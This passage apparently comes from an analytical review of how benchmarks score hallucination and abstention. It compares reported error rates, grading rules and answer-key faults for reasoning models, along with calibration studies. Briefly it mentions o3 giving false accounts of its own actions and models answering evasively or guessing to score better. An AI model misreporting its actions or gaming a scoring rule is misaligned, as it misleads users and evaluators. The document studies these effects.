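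No principle singles out a penalty of 1, with its threshold of 50%, and the choice can decide which model comes first. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader on each of its three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest Net Score (54). Fable's Net Score was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions. Carbon's Net Score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it was right on about 58.6% and wrong on 4.6%. With other penalties, the two would have scored roughly as follows:

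| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 57 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 59 | 56 | 54 | 45 |

With a penalty of half a point, the models score about the same. Jackson and colleagues had suggested that penalty for a later version of the test because a penalty of 1 favored models that don't answer. When they launched the test, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of the 36 they tested. No real model came close to refusing every question. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

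A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the model knows anything. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 1%. This means it almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the combined index but fifteenth on avoiding hallucination.

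Each AA-Omniscience question comes with an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but the prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty. Abstaining below 90% confidence and abstaining below 10% fit that instruction equally well, but a 50% threshold maximizes the expected score. The prompt therefore only partly provides the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose, and a low score may partly result from a model answering as if the penalty were larger or smaller than it is.

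### Hedged replies

The three grades separate wrong answers from abstentions, but they don't reflect whether an answer is confident or tentative. In an example from SimpleQA's grader instructions, about the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply that gives the right names but expresses uncertainty gets full credit. A reply that suggests one child may be called James, and advises checking, is graded incorrect. These tests can therefore provide evidence about guessing, but hardly any about how confident a model sounds. AA-Omniscience prevents most hedging by asking for only the answer, without explanation.

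Replies that list several candidates are harder to grade. The original SimpleQA instructions count a reply as incorrect if it offers "Malia and Sasha", "Malia and Jackie" and "Joey and Malia" as three possibilities. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues changed the rule to count a reply that never settles on one candidate as not attempted. A model can't earn credit under either rule by listing guesses until one fits, but such a reply raises the error rate on SimpleQA and the abstention rate on SimpleQA Verified.

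To find other weak spots, they had the original grader mark each reply ten times, then read the replies whose marks varied most. One question was how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The answer is seven, but a model replied that the show doesn't state the exact number. The revised instructions include more examples of such evasions so that the grader counts them as not attempted. But this reply states a falsehood about the show as fact, so the test arguably records a hallucination as an abstention.

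The line between partly correct and wrong answers is also inconsistent. One example in the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience marks version "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", even though it describes the answer as correct but incomplete. An incorrect answer loses a point, but a partly correct one does not.

### Errors in the answer key

OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the test's questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and reputable sources disagreed on others.

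Google found more problems when it cleaned the questions. Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and cut the set down for other reasons. They then dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Google applied its own criteria. It had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and questions with faulty answer keys are likely to be among them.

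The original grader was also too strict about numbers. It marked a model wrong for saying Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 when the reference answer was 2,111,578. Google added an acceptable range to such answers. Together, the removals and the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4, without any change to the model. That 4.4-point rise is larger than the two-point difference in accuracy between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Google then discarded the easiest remaining questions, which lowered the score to 55.6.

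Errors in an answer key distort scores more when wrong answers carry a penalty. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model gives the true answer to every question. It would score 97 out of 100 with no penalty, 94 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and 70 with a penalty of 9. If it abstained on the faulty questions, it would score 97 in all three cases. A test designer who sets the penalty at 9, so that models gain by answering only when they are more than 90% confident, therefore needs a much more accurate key than a designer who counts only right answers.

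### Adoption by late 2026

Kalai and colleagues call for a change to the main scoreboards, and it has been partly adopted. The clearest progress is at Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one widely quoted ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0.1 of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate).

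The 5% is enough to discourage guessing on that test. For a model with gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA record, answering one more question would raise the combined score from the two components only if the chance of being right was above about 45%. But a model that never answered would get 5 of the 15 points, while one with o4-mini's record would get about 2.5. A very accurate model can also lose points by answering more questions correctly. A model with 70 right answers, 24 wrong and 6 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80%, and it earns 7 points for accuracy and 1 for avoiding hallucination. If it turned all 6 abstentions into right answers, every question it didn't get right would be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and its total would fall from 8 points to 7.6. The Net Score, which Artificial Analysis displays on the test's own page but doesn't use in the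 index, doesn't penalize correct answers this way.

The other 85% of the index mostly rewards finished tasks and right answers. One of its tests, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond, requires a confidence score with every answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is correct. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives no credit for a task if the result contains a material hallucination. This removes the reward for a partly invented document, but such a document still scores no worse than submitting nothing.

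Reports also tend to present factuality scores separately from ability scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts AA-Omniscience in its responsible AI chapter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers factual hallucinations alongside honesty tests in its alignment assessment. Its capabilities chapter opens with software tests such as SWE-bench Pro and has no section on factual recall without search.

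The card mentions abstention in its opening summary. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Measured by accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would have looked better than Mythos 5.

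## Hallucination rates reported for released reasoning models

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report called a system card. On PersonQA, o3 was right more often than the older o1 (an accuracy of 0.59 versus 0.47) but hallucinated about twice as often (a rate of 0.33 versus 0.16). The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.36 and a hallucination rate of 0.48.

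OpenAI had expected o4-mini's result, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. It added that understanding the cause would take more research.

### How much of o3's increase came from answering more

If both PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, which is likely for the reasons given in the previous section, the remaining questions are the ones a model didn't answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures in the table are interpreted the same way. The table also includes AA-Omniscience, for which Jackson and colleagues publish each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. Multiplying that hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly gives the share it answered wrongly.

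| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |
| AA-Omniscience | o1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 57% |
| | o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 58% |
| | o4-mini | 25% | 60% | 15% | 71% |

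(For AA-Omniscience, "not answered" includes a few partly correct answers.)

On PersonQA, o3 left 8% of questions unanswered, compared with 37% for o1, and a larger share of o3's answers were wrong. If that share had been the same as o1's, o3 would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions. So about 7 points of the 17-point rise in wrong answers come from answering more often, and the other 10 come from the higher error rate per answer.

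The error rate could be higher even if o3 is no worse than o1 at any question. A model that abstains when unsure skips the questions it would most often get wrong, so a model that stops abstaining takes on harder questions. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on every question that o1 answered, its 29 extra answers per 100 questions would include 12 right and 17 wrong, which would account for the whole change. But o3 could also have learned some facts and lost others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require results for individual questions, and the system card has only totals.

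On AA-Omniscience, the two models were about equally accurate when they answered. About four fifths of the rise in wrong answers came from answering more often.

These results are what one would expect if OpenAI had chosen o3 for its accuracy. o3 abstained far less often than o1, and its wrong answers increased more than its right ones. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o1 would score 31 on PersonQA and o3 would score 26. o3 would score higher only if the penalty were below about 0.7. But the comparison is poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning and the system card doesn't explain how the training differed. The tests also cover only factual recall, not o3's false accounts of its own actions.

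### DeepSeek-R1 and summaries

The best-known hallucination rate for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a very different kind of test, summarization. For *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara had both models summarize a set of articles, then checked whether each article supported its summary. R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3, its non-reasoning predecessor. Vectara measured both rates with its own detector, HHEM, and sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents and includes hallucination detection.

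Three other sets of judges, each a pair of general language models, also found more hallucinations in R1's summaries, but the gap was much smaller:

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% |

HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). The median was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so typical summaries from the two models were about equally faithful. R1's scores varied far more than V3's, and Vectara suspects R1 wrote many borderline summaries. The company thought it too early to conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, partly because the judges gave conflicting results on whether o1 was worse than GPT-4o.

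A guessing incentive probably doesn't explain the gap. The model is given the article, so it has no missing facts to guess, and "I don't know" is hardly a sensible reply to a request for a summary. The test measures whether the model adds claims that the article doesn't support, even if they are true.

Many of R1's additions were true. One article named the hosts of a television show called *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary correctly added that the show was South Korean. In another, police found "plants" in an elaborate grow house, and R1 wrote "cannabis". For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people reviewed summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged either R1's summary or V3's, but not both. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They judged 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's to be benign, meaning that world knowledge or common sense supported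 the addition. That leaves 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. Because of how Vectara chose the articles, they aren't a random sample, but within them nearly all of R1's excess over V3 was benign. Such additions would not count as hallucinations under the definition that Kalai and colleagues use, which requires a falsehood.

Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations by giving that reasoning to V3 and asking V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The text of R1's reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause the problem. The way DeepSeek trained R1 still could, because V3 had not gone through that training.

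R1 did better than V3 on factual questions, so whether it hallucinates more than V3 depends on the task. The figures from Jackson and colleagues imply that the January 2025 version of R1 answered 31% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 62% wrongly, compared with 25% and 67% for V3. Both left 7% to 8% unanswered, so R1's lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly rather than from abstaining more. The revised R1 that DeepSeek released in May was wrong on 58%.

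### Releases since GPT-5

In OpenAI's September 2025 article on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning", though it still produced some. AA-Omniscience can be used to check whether the same is true of later models and other companies' models. The next table gives results on the first version of the test for models with reasoning on, at the highest effort setting listed. The results for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the rest from Jackson and colleagues.

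| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| | GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
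| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Z AI (open model) | GLM-4.6 | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| | GLM-5 | 27% | 25% | 48% |

The last column consists mostly of abstentions, at least for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis reports that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions, so it abstained on 6.6% and gave partly correct answers to only about 2%.

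A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it abstains more, and Google's models provide an example of each. Gemini 3 Pro knew more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Right answers rose by 17 points and wrong ones fell by 13, while abstentions became rarer. Yet the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rose from 87% to 91%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then declined far more questions than Gemini 3 Pro, which cut wrong answers by 18 points and the hallucination rate to 50%, while accuracy slipped by less than a point.

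OpenAI's models have improved less steadily. GPT-5 did only slightly better than o3 on this test, with about equal gains in accuracy and abstention. GPT-5.1 abstained much more and cut wrong answers to 32%, but GPT-5.2 abstained less, and wrong answers returned to 45%. GPT-5.3 Codex answered 13% more of the questions correctly than o3 and 12% fewer incorrectly. It also abstained slightly less than o3, so the improvement between those two models came from knowledge.

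AA-Omniscience, an outside company's benchmark with different questions, shows the same pattern that OpenAI reported for these small models on SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini (24% versus 25%) but far fewer incorrectly (41% versus 60%).

GPT-6 Astra brought a much larger change. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. The resulting drop in wrong answers depends on Sol's accuracy. If Sol matched the earlier GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis reports got 57% right, wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 20%. Higher accuracy would account for 4 of those 20 points, and the other 16 would come from a rise in unanswered or partly answered questions,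 from about 3% to 19%. Abstention explains most of the drop for any plausible value of Sol's accuracy.

Anthropic's models have moved the other way. Since the Opus 4 models, Anthropic has reduced wrong answers by building models with more knowledge, and those models abstain less. Fable 5 gave about as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro but about ten more right answers per hundred questions. The Decoder likewise attributed Fable 5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40 points to 33 on the test's combined score at launch, mainly to accuracy. Fable 5.1 was both right and wrong slightly more often than Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis found that the two effects cancelled out. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own tests of Mythos 5.1. The Decoder also reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 while answering more often when uncertain.

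Some open models changed even more abruptly than GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5 answered 25% of questions wrong, down from 64% for GLM-4.7, because it left about half the questions unanswered. It also gave fewer right answers. A February 2026 update to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash cut wrong answers from 68% to 39% and right answers from 25% to 20%. Other leading open models of the time still guessed on most questions they couldn't answer. DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong on 54% of all questions, Qwen3.5 397B on 61% and Kimi K2.5 on 42%.

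By late 2026, some models abstained on nearly all the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. On version 1.1 of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% of questions wrongly and left around 37% unanswered or partly answered. Command A+ had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%, after Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that most models could answer, so scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable. But this made the test harder, and Fable 5.1 had similar results on both versions, so the change is unlikely to explain why Carbon gave so many fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

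The top scores have improved a great deal in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test came out in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The leader scored 13. A year later, Artificial Analysis had Carbon at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 on the harder version. Greater knowledge contributed to the improvement throughout, but the sudden drops in wrong answers in Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5 came mostly or entirely from the models declining to answer more often.

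### Why these figures can't identify a cause

These results don't show what the developers changed. Z AI could have made GLM-5 more cautious by changing the reward in RLVR, by adding examples of abstention to its fine-tuning data, or by training it to follow instructions more closely. Because the test's prompt encourages abstention, a model that followed instructions more closely would abstain more on the test, but it might behave no differently in ordinary conversation, where users don't give that instruction.

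New releases also differ from old ones in size, training data and much else. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are the most useful pair to compare because their accuracy is nearly the same, which makes a large difference in knowledge unlikely. Even from this pair, we can conclude only that Google's later model abstained more often.

Reasoning models differ widely from one another. In early 2026, Grok 3 mini Reasoning gave wrong answers to 25% of the questions it didn't get right, while GLM-4.6 did so for 95%. Olmo 3.1 32B Think left 29% of all questions unanswered or partly answered, although Olmo 3's developers used a mathematics checker that marked "I don't know" as wrong. If right-or-wrong rewards push models towards guessing, other parts of their development can evidently outweigh that effect.

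Small differences between releases deserve little weight, because the figures for a single model can differ by several points between reports. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20% right and 79% wrong in OpenAI's system card, but 24% and 75% in the table that Kalai and colleagues reproduced five months later. The Decoder reported a 55% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, but the rate was 63.6% in Artificial Analysis's September figures.

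Some of the answers and abstentions credited to Fable 5 came from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a flagged question to that model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly scientific questions from AA-Omniscience and two other tests.

Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 was right on 44% of AA-Omniscience questions and wrong on 45%, while at medium effort it was right on 38% and wrong on 38%. A developer that reported the best result for each measure could therefore publish an accuracy of 44% beside an error rate of 38%, although neither setting produces both. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did report the maximum score at any effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the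 model's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

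## Comparisons of reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts

Because successive releases differ in many ways, several research groups have compared reasoning models with closely related models that had no reasoning training. Two such studies from May 2025 reached conflicting conclusions about factual errors. Studies of stated confidence also conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers paired and which questions they asked.

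### Accuracy under different kinds of training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 pairs of models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a much easier test of general knowledge. It grouped the pairs by how the developer taught the model to reason. Some developers fine-tuned a model on written examples of reasoning and then applied RLVR. Others used only reinforcement learning, or only fine-tuning, usually on a stronger reasoning model's output (distillation). The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning training.

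| Training | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
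| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

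All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, where MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost 30 points. The five trained with fine-tuning alone all had a lower average over the two tests, though two of them gained slightly on TriviaQA.

The four models that improved all went through RLVR, while the five fine-tuned models declined on average without any RLVR of their own. If right-or-wrong rewards were the main influence on factual accuracy, the four should have declined and the five should have improved.

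However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the three recipes. Seven of the eight pairs in the last two groups start from a base model (the exception, Llama 3.3 70B, had already been instruction-tuned), but only one pair in the first group does. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B had already gone through other fine-tuning, and if that lowered their factual accuracy, their reasoning versions had a lower baseline to beat. The Qwen3-32B pair compares two modes of the same model, which therefore don't differ in training.

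### Loops and mismatched answers

Abstentions and unfinished replies count as failures in accuracy scores, so accuracy can fall without the model making more false statements. Yao and colleagues had a language model search the wrong answers for two faults, including flaw repetition, where the model repeats the same faulty reasoning. When they asked DeepMath-Zero what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, it kept repeating one false quotation and never gave an answer.

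The other fault is think-answer mismatch, where the final answer contradicts the reasoning. In one example, a distilled model's reasoning about who founded the Red Hot Peppers settled on Freddie Keppard and included a note that it wasn't entirely confident. Its final answer named Fred Hager instead, with no sign of doubt.

| Share of wrong answers with the fault | SimpleQA: repetition | SimpleQA: mismatch | TriviaQA: repetition | TriviaQA: mismatch |
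|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (both stages) | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen model (fine-tuning only) | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

On TriviaQA, DeepMath-Zero's accuracy was 20 points below its base model's. The two faults together affected at most 19% of its wrong answers, or about 12% of all questions. Even if it would otherwise have answered every affected question correctly, the faults would explain only about 12 of those 20 points. A loop that never ends in an answer is neither a guess nor a hallucination, and the same is true of the unfinished replies that Liu and colleagues recorded on SUM.

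Yao and colleagues also checked whether the losses occurred because training changed the models so much that they forgot facts. The size of the changes doesn't fit that explanation, since training altered DeepMath-Zero's parameters far less than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which became more accurate.

### Opposite results for DeepSeek-R1

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models on three other tests and found much more hallucination after reasoning training. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, contrast this result with that of Yao and colleagues and describe the effect of full training pipelines as debated.

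The results conflict directly only for DeepSeek-R1, which did better than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA but worse on Li and Ng's tests. Of the other five reasoning models Li and Ng tested, four are distilled, and Yao and colleagues also found losses from distillation. The fifth is QwQ-32B.

Those tests measure something different. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, so a model that abstains less can score as less truthful even if it knows just as much. HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model chooses the correct answer from two candidates. It does not need to recall the answer and cannot abstain, and the hallucination rate they report is its error rate on that choice.

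SimpleQA and TriviaQA, by contrast, require a model to recall facts, which reasoning can help with. Gekhman and colleagues found in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that extra computation raised recall within a single model, according to *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026). The survey also cites long-form tests in which DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected counterparts. A long answer contains many claims that can be wrong, so its hallucination rate isn't comparable with the error rate for a one-line answer.

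Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty steps in the reasoning. This is useful evidence about how reasoning can go wrong. But because they picked only such questions, the sample can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's errors.

They blame the binary reward and support this with three theorems, none of which shows that the reward teaches a model to guess:

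- When correct answers are rare, the training signal is very noisy. If 1% of attempts succeed, the signal's standard deviation is about ten times its average. Noise can make training unstable, but it doesn't favour a wrong answer over an abstention.
- To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep its outputs varied, which makes false outputs more likely. In practice, policy entropy usually falls sharply during RLVR, as Cui and colleagues measured.
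- A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns nothing and receives no signal to change. This is true, but it applies equally to a model that always abstains. It explains how RLVR can leave an error in place, not how it would create one.

### Reasoning models that state lower confidence

The evidence on confidence is more favourable to reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. Every model had to work out an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

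Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, which suggests a copying error. Without them, the count is 21 of 24. The table gives the other four models' results on the two factual tests. The last column estimates average stated confidence by adding the ECE to the accuracy, as in the earlier table of training experiments.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
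|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 73% after 72% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 85% → 77% |
| | NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.30 → 0.20 | 81% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | TriviaQA | 72% → 74% | 0.13 → 0.05 | 85% → 79% |
| | NonambigQA | 52% → 47% | 0.30 → 0.22 | 81% → 69% |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.03 | 90% → 85% |
| | NonambigQA | 64% → 57% | 0.25 → 0.21 | 89% → 78% |
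| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 72% → 69% | 0.13 → 0.10 | 85% → 79% |
| | NonambigQA | 51% → 45% | 0.30 → 0.29 | 81% → 74% |

The reasoning models were better calibrated because they stated lower confidence. Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement, because all four were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on NonambigQA. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in all eight rows. They were still overconfident, especially on NonambigQA, and the distilled Qwen model rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

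Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to slow thinking, by which they mean considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. They tested this on the distilled Qwen model by editing its reasoning and then asking again for an answer and a confidence level:

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.06 | 0.19 |
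| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Removing the alternatives from the model's reasoning left it about as badly calibrated as removing all of the reasoning, although its accuracy hardly changed. As expected, the model became more confident, because the edit kept only the steps that supported the final answer and discarded the alternatives that had been lowering its confidence.

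The bottom row helps separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning. Without reasoning, the distilled model's implied confidence was about 85% on TriviaQA and 82% on NonambigQA, almost exactly the same as the ordinary Qwen2.5 model's. The distilled model stated lower confidence only after writing out its reasoning, so reasoning training had not lowered its confidence in general.

Yoon and colleagues also gave three non-reasoning models examples of slow thinking in the prompt, and all three became better calibrated on both tests. GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and from 0.34 to 0.13 on NonambigQA, with no change in its parameters.

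The results are less favourable for agreement among repeated answers. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and treated the level of agreement as the model's confidence. The ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose for the models with only one stage of training. Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.183, compared with 0.110 for its base model, even though it answered slightly more questions correctly, so its samples probably agreed more often on wrong answers. Reasoning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more realistic while making disagreement among its repeated answers a less reliable warning of error.

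### When the model reasons for longer

More reasoning seems to improve calibration only up to a point. Yoon and colleagues stopped reasoning models at ten points during their reasoning and found that calibration improved fairly steadily as the reasoning progressed. But when they added "Wait" to make the models continue past their natural stopping point, calibration didn't reliably improve further.

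*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. An overconfident model's ECE should fall by about as much as its accuracy rises if its confidence stays the same, so confidence probably rose by around 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and the ECE went up. The same increase in confidence can therefore look like better calibration on questions that reasoning helps to solve and worse calibration on facts the model doesn't know.

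The clearest figures come from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Because every answer to these questions is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Mei and colleagues also found that four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They tested no non-reasoning counterparts, so this doesn't show that reasoning training caused the overconfidence. In 2023, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* had found that non-reasoning models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%.

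Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make the strongest claim against longer reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how much confidence scientists on the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had assigned to statements in its reports. As the reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of that confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a second set of statements, about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

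This is a different kind of overconfidence, because the model was judging how sure the experts were rather than how likely its own answer was to be right. It could overrate the evidence for a climate claim while being quite unsure of its rating. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

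These results are easier to reconcile with those of Yoon and colleagues if early and later reasoning have different effects. Some reasoning can expose doubts by leading a model to consider alternatives it would have missed by answering at once. Once it has considered them, it may use further reasoning to find support for its choice. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Model size may also matter, since Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models.

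### Which comparisons isolate a cause

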